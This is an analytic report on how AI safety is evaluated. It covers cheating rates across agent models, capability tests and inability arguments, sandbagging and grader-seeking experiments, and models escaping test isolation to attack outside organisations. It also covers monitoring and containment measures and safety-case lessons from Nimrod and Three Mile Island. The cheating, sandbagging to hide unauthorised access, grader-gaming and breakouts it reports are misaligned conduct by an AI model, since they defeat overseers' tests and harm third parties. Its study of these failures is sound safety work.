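Every model the institute tested sometimes tried to cheat. According to Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 12.6 per cent of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8 per cent. Models often failed to admit the cheating when questioned afterwards, so asking them cannot replace reading the record. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) built a similar tool to search its old test logs and found several cases in which an agent had obtained the solution or exploited the way the test was graded. Such cases are failures of conduct, and they also make the original test scores unreliable.

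*Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) builds known opportunities to cheat into programming tasks, so that a program can detect automatically whether the agent has used one, without an AI or human judge. This gives a much more dependable count of how often agents use the planted cheats, though an agent could still find an opening that the designers had not planned.

### Twenty models and 25 scenarios

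Gray Swan's tracker, which opened to the public in early December 2026, gives buyers such measurements. Its reward-hacking test covers 20 models and measures how often their agents cheat to complete ordinary tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that the test has 25 scenarios in 11 environments and repeats each variant five times. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space deleted a large file that another team was still using.

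| Model | Developer | Average share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google DeepMind | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google DeepMind | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

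All the models faced the same scenarios, and the gap between the best and worst models is far too large to be due to chance. A buyer has good reason not to let either of the two worst work unsupervised on tasks like these. Smaller gaps are less certain. The confidence interval for Claude Opus 5.5 runs from 1.2 to 7.8 per cent, so its lead over Gemini 4 Neon could easily be smaller than it looks.

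The low rates are harder to use. An average of 0.8 per cent could mean that the agent cheats in 0.8 per cent of runs in every scenario, or in 20 per cent of runs in one scenario and never in the other 24. In the second case, a buyer whose work resembled that scenario would have a serious problem even with the best model in the table. Gray Swan publishes results for each environment, so a buyer can check the one closest to its own work.

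By the same arithmetic as before, an agent that never cheated in 25 scenarios could still cheat in about 11 per cent of all scenarios, if the 25 are a random sample of the buyer's tasks. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, but this also makes it hard for a buyer to judge how closely the items resemble its own tasks. The rate does not measure how much harm a typical cheat would do, or how the agent would behave in a team like those in Vaid's experiments.

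Faisal reports that Google's newest models were among the strongest at resisting hidden instructions in the material they read, so the ranking of models depends on the hazard, and a buyer should also look at other tests. Gray Swan sells private evaluations to AI developers, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest.

### From one failure to a class of failures

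A red team's findings form a partial map of the dangerous states, and each finding fills in more of the map when developers understand its cause better. Suppose a tester of the seven-state system finds the run S, B, D, X. A developer who blocks only *b* at S stops that run but leaves the route through A and C open. Blocking the fault itself, *b* at B, stops every run through D, but testers would still have to find the other fault, *b* at C, separately.

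A failure is more likely to represent a class if it comes from a general tendency. Most of the accidents that Li and colleagues found happened because an autopilot overestimated what the car could do when it began to cross a junction. An engineer who knows this can predict other junctions where the car will crash. Cheating by AI agents also seems to spread beyond the task where it starts. When Vaid gave agents a new problem and an empty record, 70 per cent of those that had earlier seen an accepted cheat cheated again, compared with 32 per cent of those whose earlier record had also been empty.

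Other findings are more isolated. Zou (2025), in *Current State of AI Agent Security*, reports that 15 to 50 per cent of attacks on AI agents also work on other models, so at least half do not. A software fault that appears once in 5,000 years may have nothing in common with the next fault found, and removing it barely changes the overall failure rate.

Developers can test whether a repair covers a class of failures by trying it on failures they did not use to design it. Efroni does this by giving agents instructions with varying amounts of information about a planted cheat, to see whether the instructions also prevent cheats they don't mention. If a repair stops only the examples in the red team's report, the next red team will probably find similar ones.

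A repair also changes the system that the earlier tests examined. Littlewood and Strigini warn that a bad fix can make a program less reliable by any amount, and that the only way to gain confidence in a fix seems to be another long run without failure. If a model fails after three million clean trials and is retrained, the developer has to start counting again from zero unless they can show that the retraining changed nothing else.

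## Capability evaluations and arguments from inability

Clean trials and red-teaming provide evidence about what a system does, and retraining can make that evidence out of date. Evidence about what a system cannot do would be more useful, because it would apply to every policy the system might follow. A developer who had it could argue that the system is safe because it lacks a capability the harm would require (an *inability argument*).

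AI companies look for this evidence with capability evaluations. *Frontier Capability Assessments*, an industry report from the Frontier Model Forum, states that the goal is to determine whether a model has capabilities that could increase risks to public safety and security.

### One missing ability covers every policy

If the seven-state system cannot perform *b*, it cannot reach X from S, so it needs no shield or recovery rule.

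To make this argument, an analyst has to work backward from the harm and find an ability that every path to it requires. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets its thresholds this way. It defines a *critical capability level* as the smallest set of capabilities a model would need to cause severe harm along the main foreseeable paths. Google accepts the risk of a model that stays below all the thresholds, because such a model should lack the capabilities to contribute substantially to the harm. The argument doesn't cover paths that nobody foresaw.

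Touzet and colleagues point out that capability scores are inputs to a risk model, not its output, since they leave out who might misuse a system and against which targets. Inability is the special case where one input can be enough to determine the risk. If the risk an AI adds is a product of several factors and one of them is zero, the added risk is zero whatever the others are.

Google relied on such an argument for Gemini 3 Pro. According to Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside evaluators found that the model had a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances. Google's experts accepted that this could affect users in rare situations, but considered severe harm very unlikely because the model was not capable enough of stealth and situational awareness. Google thus tolerated a worrying result about the model's behaviour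 because of a claim about its abilities, so it was important that the claim was right.

### Why a low score is not enough

A model that passes a test has the ability being tested, but a model that fails may also have it, because other instructions, better tools or more attempts might have worked. A test result is therefore a lower bound on ability, while an argument that a model is unable to do something requires an upper bound.

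Let *t* be the best performance that testers obtained, *c* the best that anyone could obtain before the next round of tests, and *h* the level that the harm requires. Testers know only that *t* ≤ *c*, but the argument needs *c* < *h*. The developer has to justify a margin *g* for which

c ≤ t + g < h.

The margin must allow for testers failing to elicit the model's full ability, for later improvements, and for the model underperforming on purpose. The test must also measure something that the real harm requires, or comparing *t* with *h* makes no sense.

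*Elicitation* means getting a model to perform as well as it can. For its cybersecurity challenges, Google gives the model tools and a program that prompts it to plan. The model makes between 10 and 200 attempts at each challenge, and Google counts the challenge as solved if any attempt succeeds. The number of attempts matters because a model that succeeds in 1 per cent of attempts has about a 60 per cent chance of failing 50 times in a row, but only about a 13 per cent chance of failing 200 times in a row.

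Google acknowledges that others may put much more effort than it does into eliciting dangerous capabilities. The exception is AI research, where Google doubts that anyone will try much harder than it does, so it can also use its own rate of progress as evidence. Elicitation is difficult even for a model's developer. Anthropic's *2025 Pilot Risk Report* claims that deception capabilities were weak on complex tasks, but notes that Anthropic lacked high confidence in its elicitation of them.

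To allow for later improvements, Google sets an *alert threshold* below each critical level. According to Google DeepMind's model card *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026), if a model stays under this threshold, Google assumes that models developed before the next regular tests will stay under the critical level. The assumption can also extend to related models. For its Gemini 3.5 audio models, Google DeepMind (2026) referred to tests of two other models in the Gemini 3 series.

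The cybersecurity results show how quickly a margin can shrink. Gemini 2.5 models solved 6 of the 12 hardest challenges, and Gemini 3 Pro solved 11, which put it above the alert threshold. Google concluded that the model was still below the critical level because it could not complete any of 13 new challenges, each simulating an attack from start to finish.

A model can improve a lot while still scoring zero on such challenges. If it has an independent 50 per cent chance of completing each stage of a six-stage attack, it completes the whole attack 1.6 per cent of the time. With a 90 per cent chance per stage, it succeeds 53 per cent of the time. Scores for individual stages would give an earlier warning than the number of completed attacks.

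Finally, the test must represent the real task. For an inability argument, anyone capable of the harm should be able to pass the test, so that failing it rules out the harm. Google's multiple-choice questions on biology and chemistry are such a test, since they cover knowledge that is necessary but not sufficient for causing harm. A model that answers them well may still be harmless, so high scores lead to further work. Google also considered early results from Panoplia Laboratories' randomised trial of whether language models help novices with physical laboratory work.

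A test harder than the real task gives false reassurance. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* reports that DeepMind acknowledged its tests of stealth and situational awareness might be too hard or too specific.

### Scores on stealth and situational awareness

Phuong and colleagues compared Gemini 2.5 Pro with human participants on DeepMind's five stealth tests. They set a pass rate that the model had to reach on each of the eleven awareness tests. The outside reviewers objected that this pass rate was arbitrary. DeepMind had already conceded that it had few human results and that they were noisy.

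Requiring a pass rate is reasonable for these abilities, even though a single success is enough in the cybersecurity tests. A hacker can often fail many times with little consequence, while a model that fails to hide something may alert its overseers on the first attempt. But a low success rate is less reassuring when many copies of a model are running and nobody checks most of what they do.

Google has since used both sets of tests on newer models:

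| Model | Situational awareness | Stealth | Google's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (November 2025) | Solved 3 of 11 tests | Solved 1 of 4 tests | Critical level not reached |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro with Deep Think (February 2026) | Nearly 100% success on three tests that no other model had solved consistently; inconsistent on others | Similar to Gemini 3 Pro | Alert threshold not reached |

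Google tested a slightly earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro, with 50 attempts per test. Its report gives the number of stealth tests as five in one place and four in another. Both sets of results predate the Gemini 4 models.

Gemini 3.1 Pro almost always solved three of the eleven awareness tests, which weakens the inability argument more than that number might suggest. Nine of the eleven tests require the same insight about changing a setting, so the model solved at least one of those nine and is evidently capable of the insight. When it fails the other tests of this type, the reason may be a lack of persistence or skill with tools, in which case the failures would be poor evidence that it lacks awareness.

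In April 2026, Google replaced its exploratory levels for these abilities with a formal threshold. A model reaches it when Google can no longer rule out that, without extra safeguards, the model could significantly undermine human control. Google places this threshold in a tier below its critical levels, for risks it considers significant but not severe.

### A model that holds back

A sandbagging model deliberately performs below its ability, and better tests may not solve the problem. Suppose a developer thinks a model is equally likely to have or lack a dangerous ability, and has a test that detects the ability 95 per cent of the time if the model does its best. If the model does its best and fails, the chance that it has the ability falls from 50 per cent to about 5 per cent.

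Now suppose a model with the ability has a 20 per cent chance of hiding it. It would then fail the test with probability 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 0.24. After a failure, the chance that the model has the ability is 0.24/1.24, or about 19 per cent. Even a test that never missed the ability in a model doing its best would only reduce this chance to 0.2/1.2, or about 17 per cent. Repeating the test would not help if a model that hid its ability did so every time.

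A developer can argue that a model needs situational awareness and stealth to hide most dangerous abilities convincingly, and then test for those two. This argument is circular when applied to the tests of awareness and stealth themselves. The outside reviewers argue that a model with even modest strategic awareness would have both the means and an incentive to do badly on tests of awareness. They add that a sufficiently stealthy model would, by definition, defeat the tests for stealth, so these tests become less reliable as models approach the level that matters.

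Evaluators cannot tell from scores alone whether a model is sandbagging, or deliberately underperforming. Gemini 3 Pro solved nearly twice as many hard cybersecurity challenges as the Gemini 2.5 models but did much worse than them on one stealth test. Google does not suggest that the model held back, and many changes in training could lower one score, but a sandbagging model could have produced the same results.

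Models do sometimes underperform deliberately. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) recounts a case from Anthropic's documentation of Claude Mythos. A model that had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers submitted a worse solution than it could have, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". It did this to hide its cheating, but a model could hide dangerous capabilities in the same way.

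That case came to light because the model had written out its reasoning, and reading that reasoning is one of the better ways to look for sandbagging. Google judged 99.98 per cent of Gemini 3 Pro's reasoning transcripts comprehensible and 99.85 per cent informative about the model's output, though it warns that this legibility may be fragile. A model can also act on a belief without writing it down. The outside reviewers also wanted DeepMind to examine the model's internals with interpretability methods and to use techniques designed to bring out hidden abilities.

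Recognising a test can make a model behave better or worse. In *Testing Gemini models for scheming tendencies*, Gemini models misbehaved in about 2 to 3 per cent of simulated tasks, and in up to 8 per cent when an AI auditor tried to provoke them. The models correctly recognised some scenarios as tests, which usually made them act more safely but sometimes led them to misbehave. The measured rates could therefore be lower or higher than the rates in real use, though the more common effect would make them lower.

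### Behaving well for the grader

Højmark and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI studied a related problem. During training, an automated grader scores a model's answers. As long as the grader rewards the right behaviour, a model that does what its developers intend behaves identically to one that does whatever scores well, so ordinary tests cannot distinguish them.

To separate the two, the researchers changed what models believed about the grader. They further trained two copies of the same model on invented documents. One copy learned that the grader rewarded finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership preferred honesty, and the other learned the reverse. The researchers used training instead of a prompt because a model might disbelieve claims in a prompt or recognise the set-up as a test. Each copy then faced coding tasks where it had to either keep an explicit promise of honesty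 or break it to finish the work.

The researchers did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 model from an earlier and a later stage of the same training run, using about 300 trials for each condition:

| Stage of training | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when it believed the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
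| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later version was already breaking the promise at close to the 87 per cent rate before it read any of the documents. Believing that the grader rewarded honesty made it honest 91 per cent of the time, even though it also believed that OpenAI's leadership wanted the task finished. A tester who saw only this honest behaviour could easily conclude that the model valued honesty.

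Across 14 coding evaluations, the model's tendency to side with the grader over users or developers generally grew during training, although the strength of the trend varied. Results changed comparatively little when the conflict was between two other parties, such as users and developers. The growth was therefore specific to the grader rather than part of a general increase in how strongly the documents affected the model.

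These versions of o3 had no safety training, so the percentages do not apply to the model OpenAI released. The researchers expect the underlying problem to affect safety training too. A model that learns only what a grader rewards in particular settings can score better without changing what it pursues.

Reading the model's reasoning would catch only some of this. On tests designed to reveal grader-seeking, two versions of o3 mentioned the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts but took actions aimed at it in 39 to 42 per cent. So at least 7 per cent of the transcripts contained such an action without any mention of the grader.

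A model that seeks high scores will show its full ability on a capability test if it believes the grader rewards success. It may hold back if it believes the grader rewards models that appear harmless.

### Astra reaches the threshold

An inability argument no longer holds once the model gains the missing ability. OpenAI's most serious cybersecurity threshold, Critical, applies to a model that can find unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems and develop working attacks on them without human help. It also applies to a model that can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets when given only a general goal.

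Earlier OpenAI models had stayed below this level. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could no longer rule out that Astra, an unreleased model, had reached the level. The conclusion followed a few days of internal tests. OpenAI paused any work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) notes that the company's own framework required it to slow development until the right safeguards were in place.

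In the terms used earlier, OpenAI could no longer defend *t* + *g* < *h*, though it had not shown that Astra's ability had reached *h*. Acting at that point is the correct use of an inability argument, because the developer has to justify the claim that the model lacks the ability. A company that waited for proof of the ability would keep relying on the argument after losing the evidence for it.

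By 18 August, OpenAI was describing the evidence that Astra might meet the threshold as preliminary. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) reported a two-week pause in some training of the company's latest models, and its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI was responding both to Astra and to an incident in which other models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

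On 1 September, 25 days after the first announcement, OpenAI concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that the model did meet the threshold, making it the first model OpenAI had placed at that level. Astra had scored 100 per cent on an existing test of attack skills. OpenAI was concerned that the model might have seen some of that material in training, so it built a new test from 20 recently disclosed flaws. During that test, Astra discovered and used two previously unknown flaws. In separate expert-led assessments, it developed working attacks on a well-protected browser and operating system.

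A few successes like these settle whether a model has an ability, which no number of failures could do. They also show why the threshold has to apply to the model with the right tools and access. OpenAI's published scores reflect the version available to defenders through a special access programme, while its ordinary users get a more restricted one.

### The argument that has to take over

As long as OpenAI could argue that its models lacked this ability, the argument covered both criminals misusing a model and a model acting on its own. After Astra crossed the threshold, OpenAI treated these as two separate pathways, each with its own safeguards.

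OpenAI trained Astra to refuse harmful requests to reduce misuse. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of a set of attempts to get around its restrictions, compared with 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. This is a large improvement, but refusing a request is different from being unable to fulfil it. If ten different attempts each had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of success, there would be a 59 per cent chance that at least one succeeded. OpenAI therefore also uses classifiers to detect abuse, places tighter restrictions on risky accounts and limits access to the most advanced features.

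Under Google's framework, the company may also judge that releasing a model adds little misuse risk if a competitor has already released an equally capable model with weaker safeguards. This may be true of one release, but it doesn't show that the total risk is acceptable, and several companies could each use the same reasoning.

For harm that a model causes on its own, a developer can argue that the model will not try. OpenAI tested this with tasks from the evaluation involved in the Hugging Face incident, adding tempting targets in the surrounding security infrastructure. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to reach them in 56 per cent of tests without its usual safeguards, and Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but like a certificate, it supports a claim about one policy. It also came from a test, and Højmark and colleagues give reason to ask whether a model would behave the same way if it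 expected a different reward or no grader.

A developer can also make a control argument, that safeguards would stop the model if it did try. Like a shield, these safeguards could cover every policy if they work in time. In OpenAI's monitoring, detectors first inspect the model's internal activity at every step and pass concerns to more powerful automated investigators. During training and testing, OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of the system flagging a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the work it covers.

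An hour is long enough for a fast agent to do damage, so the argument for this stage depends heavily on isolation. OpenAI runs higher-risk work in closed environments with restricted internet access. Isolation can restore a form of inability, since even a highly skilled model cannot attack computers on a network it cannot reach. For the released model, OpenAI uses classifiers that can automatically stop suspicious activity.

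Containment works better for some abilities than for others, because skill at finding security flaws helps a model escape from a closed computing environment and knowledge of chemistry does not. OpenAI designed its controls so that one breach alone would not give a model access to the internet or other internal networks. Astra has combined several flaws into a single attack, so OpenAI also needs evidence that the layers do not share a weakness and that breaching one does not make the next easier to breach.

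Google has specified in advance what must replace the argument from inability when a model reaches each of its thresholds. For models that reach a critical level, it requires an assessment of the remaining risk, supported by a safety case, before external release. For models that reach the lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness, it requires periodic risk assessments but no safety case. It may accept such a model if safeguards make the remaining risk acceptable, or if it judges that the model is very unlikely to have dangerous tendencies. That judgement would depend on evidence about the behaviour of a model that Google already believed could evade basic oversight.

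## What decision-makers were told, and what happened

The people who make such judgements rarely do the analysis themselves. They see a report of it, and after an accident, investigators can compare that report with what went wrong.

### The Nimrod that was "safe anyway"

On 2 September 2006, XV230, a Royal Air Force Nimrod reconnaissance aircraft, caught fire in flight over Afghanistan. All 14 people on board died. According to Risktec's *The folly of ‘paper safety’*, fuel had most likely overflowed from a tank during air-to-air refuelling and ignited on a hot pipe. Design flaws introduced in 1969, 1979 and 1989 contributed.

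The manufacturer, BAE Systems, wrote the first two phases of the Nimrod aircraft's safety case, and a Ministry of Defence team wrote the third, with the company QinetiQ as independent adviser. In *The Nimrod Review*, the official inquiry's report, Haddon-Cave (2009) called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" that "missed the key dangers".

The safety case was organised by hazard, so in form it was a partial map of dangerous states. But the inquiry found that BAE Systems had left about 40 per cent of the hazards open and another 30 per cent unclassified. The ministry could have used this unfinished list to decide where to look next, but not to conclude that the aircraft was safe.

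London Review of Books' *Normalisation of deviance* quotes the inquiry's finding that the people involved already assumed the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown successfully for 30 years. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* describes the safety case as an exercise in documentation rather than analysis. Leveson warned about this kind of confirmation bias.

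The flying record was also weaker evidence than it seemed. All three design flaws had been present only since 1989, so when work on the safety case began in 2001, the fleet had flown with them for about 12 years, not 30. Only flights with in-flight refuelling tested the most likely route to the fire. Earlier incidents should also have served as warnings.

The inquiry concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risks and prevented the loss, according to the summary in Parallel Project Training's *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*. Even allowing for hindsight, this judgement is convincing, because the fire needed only a source of fuel near a hot pipe, which is exactly what a search for fire hazards is meant to find.

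The work took nearly four years and cost more than £400,000, so spending more would not necessarily have helped. Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review* reports that the inquiry's list of common faults in safety cases included too little input from the people who operate the equipment, and audits that check how a document was produced but not whether it is right. Haddon-Cave recommended renaming safety cases "risk cases", so that the people writing them would start from what could go wrong. UK Parliament's *Defence Secretary makes Nimrod review statement* (2009) records that the government's response included a new military aviation authority and changes to how the ministry managed airworthiness.

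### A reactor study with the right route in it

The Nimrod safety case missed the sequence of events that led to the loss of the aircraft in 2006. The American Reactor Safety Study of 1975 included the first part of the sequence that led to the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the country's worst at a commercial reactor, but the study had little effect on the rules before the accident.

Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, led the study for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC). It took three years, about 70 person-years of work and $4 million. The team used event trees and fault trees to trace possible accidents at two reactors, and estimated that a reactor's core would melt about once in 20,000 years of operation.

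Licensing at the time depended mainly on fixed requirements. A designer had to show that a reactor could survive a set list of accidents, even if any single safety component failed. A sudden break in one of the largest cooling pipes received the most attention. Rasmussen's team found that small leaks, and routine disturbances followed by further failures, contributed more to the risk. In one branch of their event trees, a relief valve opened to lower the pressure and then failed to close.

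Public debate centred on the total risk. The study's summary compared the danger from 100 reactors with that from falling meteorites. In 1978, a review group under the physicist Harold Lewis praised how the study set out accident sequences and recommended wider use of its methods. The group also found that Rasmussen's team had greatly understated the uncertainty in its figures. In January 1979, the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary and said it no longer considered the estimate of total risk reliable.

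### Three Mile Island

Ten weeks later, on 28 March 1979, the pumps that supplied water to the steam generators stopped at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The reactor shut down automatically. A relief valve opened as designed but then stuck open, and cooling water escaped through it for more than two hours.

A light in the control room showed that the valve had received the signal to close, and the operators took this to mean that it had closed. Another instrument suggested that the system held too much water, so they cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

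The accident did not contradict the proof that the reactor could survive a large pipe break, because no large pipe had broken. The commission President Carter appointed to investigate concluded that, on the Reactor Safety Study's figures, people should have expected an accident like this one by then, since American power reactors had run for more than 400 reactor-years.

The study's headline figure, however, was one core melt in 20,000 reactor-years, which gives only about a 2 per cent chance of one within 400. That figure covers only core melts. Small leaks were fairly common in the study's model, but it assumed that emergency cooling would deal with nearly all of them. The cooling system at Three Mile Island worked until the operators turned it down. Rasmussen's team had counted human errors mainly as steps that someone forgot or carried out wrongly, and had hardly considered operators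 who misunderstood the situation and switched off working equipment. The study therefore included the leak but underestimated the chance that it would lead to a core melt.

An earlier incident could have corrected that weighting. In 1977, a relief valve of this kind stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and operators there also cut back the emergency cooling. The reactor was running at low power, and they noticed the open valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at the company that designed both reactors wrote internal warnings about the incident, but the operators at Three Mile Island did not receive clear instructions.

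The reactor's containment building kept nearly all the radioactive material inside. People living nearby received an average dose of about 1 millirem, less than a chest X-ray gives. The containment worked even though its designers had not foreseen the operators' mistake, because it did not depend on how the accident began.

After the accident, the NRC required better indicators of valve positions, more training on simulators, and new emergency procedures. Under the old procedures, operators had to identify which accident was happening before they could follow the instructions for it. The new ones started from what operators could observe, such as temperature and pressure. The change resembled moving from a plan to a policy that covers many states, because operators could act correctly without knowing how the reactor had got into its present state.

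The accident also restored interest in risk modelling. In 1988, the NRC asked the operator of every nuclear plant to search for weaknesses specific to that plant. In 1995, it adopted a policy of using probabilistic methods more widely to complement the older fixed requirements.

### Models under test that reached outside systems

In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken into other systems during internal cybersecurity tests. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* explains that the models were running with reduced safeguards so that testers could measure their full abilities. They got past the controls meant to isolate them and compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and of Hugging Face's systems, though nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Fortune (2026) reported that another technology company, Modal Labs, was also affected.

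OpenAI's disclosure led Anthropic to check its own tests. *Anthropic says its AI models hacked 3 organizations during testing* (Chan, 2026) reports that the company reviewed more than 141,000 runs and found three incidents, each affecting a different organisation. Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all its cybersecurity tests the same day. It notified the three organisations four days later. On 4 August, the UK's AI Security Institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the internet during one of the institute's tests.

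| Tests | Assumption that failed | Systems reached |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's internal tests | The isolation would hold | OpenAI's research systems, Hugging Face, Modal Labs |
| Anthropic's tests with an outside partner | The test environment had no internet connection | Three outside organisations |
| The AI Security Institute's test | A model with internet access would stay within its task | Systems on the live internet |

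Capability tests create this problem because they have to let a model do its best. Testers remove the safeguards that would make it refuse, so the safety of the test depends on containment. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company had relied largely on a single layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. When that configuration was wrong, no other layer could reliably stop the model.

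The failure involved the models' behavior as well as their containment. Anthropic's models had been told that they had no internet access. When they found evidence that they did, they may have interpreted it to fit the belief that everything around them was simulated. In its preliminary analysis, Anthropic calls this motivated reasoning, and also finds that the models were willing to take harmful actions to complete a narrow task. Anthropic had described both tendencies in earlier documents about its models' policy, but the testing arrangements didn't allow enough for them.

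Both companies had been watching other activities more closely than evaluations. OpenAI had focused its monitoring on models in use inside the company and on its most advanced training runs, which it considered the highest risk. Anthropic had begun a large security programme in April and moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. It concedes that this work missed evaluations, especially those of outside partners. Both companies knew about evaluations but underestimated their share of the risk, as had happened with small leaks in reactors.

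Anthropic had generally reviewed only a sample of test transcripts, after the tests ended. If each of the three incidents involved a single run, a random check of one run in a hundred would have had about a 3 per cent chance of including at least one of them.

### Repairs after the incidents

OpenAI paused research runs in which its most advanced models could execute code or use tools with internet access, then decided case by case which could resume. For any model at least as capable as Sol, it now requires monitoring for all reinforcement learning (training by trial and error, with rewards for success) and evaluations that involve tools. For Astra, the requirement covers any use of the model with tools.

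In November, OpenAI described further safeguards. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), training takes place without an internet connection, and work stops automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet. Staff can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of giving the order. That is much faster than the half-hour periods OpenAI described in August for raising an alert and responding to it, but the 35 seconds don't include the time needed to notice a problem.

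Anthropic introduced a classifier that blocks escape attempts before they run, ends the task and alerts a person. It also paused higher-risk training environments for several weeks. Outside testers must now verify the isolation before each evaluation, tell the model explicitly what it may not do, and monitor it throughout. They must also confirm that the task can be solved, because an agent with an impossible task is more likely to look for a solution outside the permitted area.

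Anthropic then looked for a deeper cause. It trained a model on 80 environments in which cheating could earn a reward, then tested it in simulations based partly on the summer's incidents. The model tended to break out of its simulated container and attack other simulated systems. Anthropic's publicly available models misbehaved less.

The experiment is good evidence that rewarding cheating can produce this kind of behaviour. It is weaker evidence that the public models are safe, since Anthropic's models had reached real systems that summer and another AI model simulated the results of every action. Anthropic does not think cheating during training was the only cause.

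Monitoring also depends on people acting on its warnings. Anthropic found that human reviewers had sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed training environments as false alarms, which kept those environments in use for longer. The company is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a warning.

### A written dissent and a veto

On 28 September, OpenAI published guidelines for deciding whether a training run may start or continue. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally the documentation would amount to a safety case, though OpenAI calls that an aspiration and accepts that matching the rigour of aviation or nuclear power will be hard.

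The report by 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, for a Chinese financial news site, describes the procedure:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers how it trains the model to behave, how it contains the model and how it monitors it.
2. Someone else writes a dissent, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk.
3. The training team has to answer the dissent.
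4. Senior leaders review the documents. They include a research head or vice-president, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.

If a problem such as a newly discovered security flaw undermines the safety case, OpenAI has to start a prepared plan to pause every affected run. Auditors must have enough access to check the claims, and the leader of a run is accountable for its safety case, including in performance reviews. OpenAI was still putting these measures into practice when it published them.

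Adding a dissent to the safety case combines the two strategies. The safety case is an argument that one run is acceptable, and the dissenter searches for routes to harm that the argument leaves out. The dissent also addresses one of the Nimrod inquiry's complaints, because it gives somebody the job of finding fault.

The veto helps only if the reviewers see different things. If three reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, there is an 87.5 per cent chance that at least one will spot it. If all three rely on the same document and it omits the flaw, they may be no more likely to spot it than one reviewer would be. Vetoes also stop some sound runs. If each of the three wrongly objects to one sound run in ten, independently of the others, they will block about 27 per cent of sound runs.

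Staff also have to feel safe to dissent. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, one of whom had helped lead its work on safety cases. Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that the company's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak openly. According to the Associated Press, OpenAI said that the three had broken rules on sensitive information and that the decision was not about safety concerns or speaking out. Whichever account is right, staff who believe that disagreement is risky will write weaker dissents, and a senior reviewer could not tell from reading one that its author had held back.

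David Robinson, who wrote the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches before resigning, also doubts that procedures are enough. The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026) reports that he blames the company's culture rather than a missing rule, because the rush from one launch to the next leaves too little room for care. OpenAI replied that it keeps strengthening its safety practices.

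### What the rules ask developers to show

The European Union's *Code of Practice* for general-purpose AI comes closest to calling for a map of dangerous states. Developers can follow it voluntarily to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Touzet and colleagues note that it explicitly calls on signatories to model systemic risks. Developers build scenarios for each such risk, estimate how likely and how severe the harm would be, and decide whether the risk is acceptable. They then report to the European Commission's AI Office. Developers define most of the criteria for acceptable risk themselves.

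California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act, known as SB 53, relies more on disclosure and does not require a regulator's approval before release. Large developers must publish a safety framework, follow it, and publish a report with each new frontier model. They must also send the state government summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use of their models. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident.

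Developers must report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. But a loss of control counts only if it causes death or injury. A separate provision covers models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, except in tests designed to elicit such behaviour. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face might not qualify under either provision.

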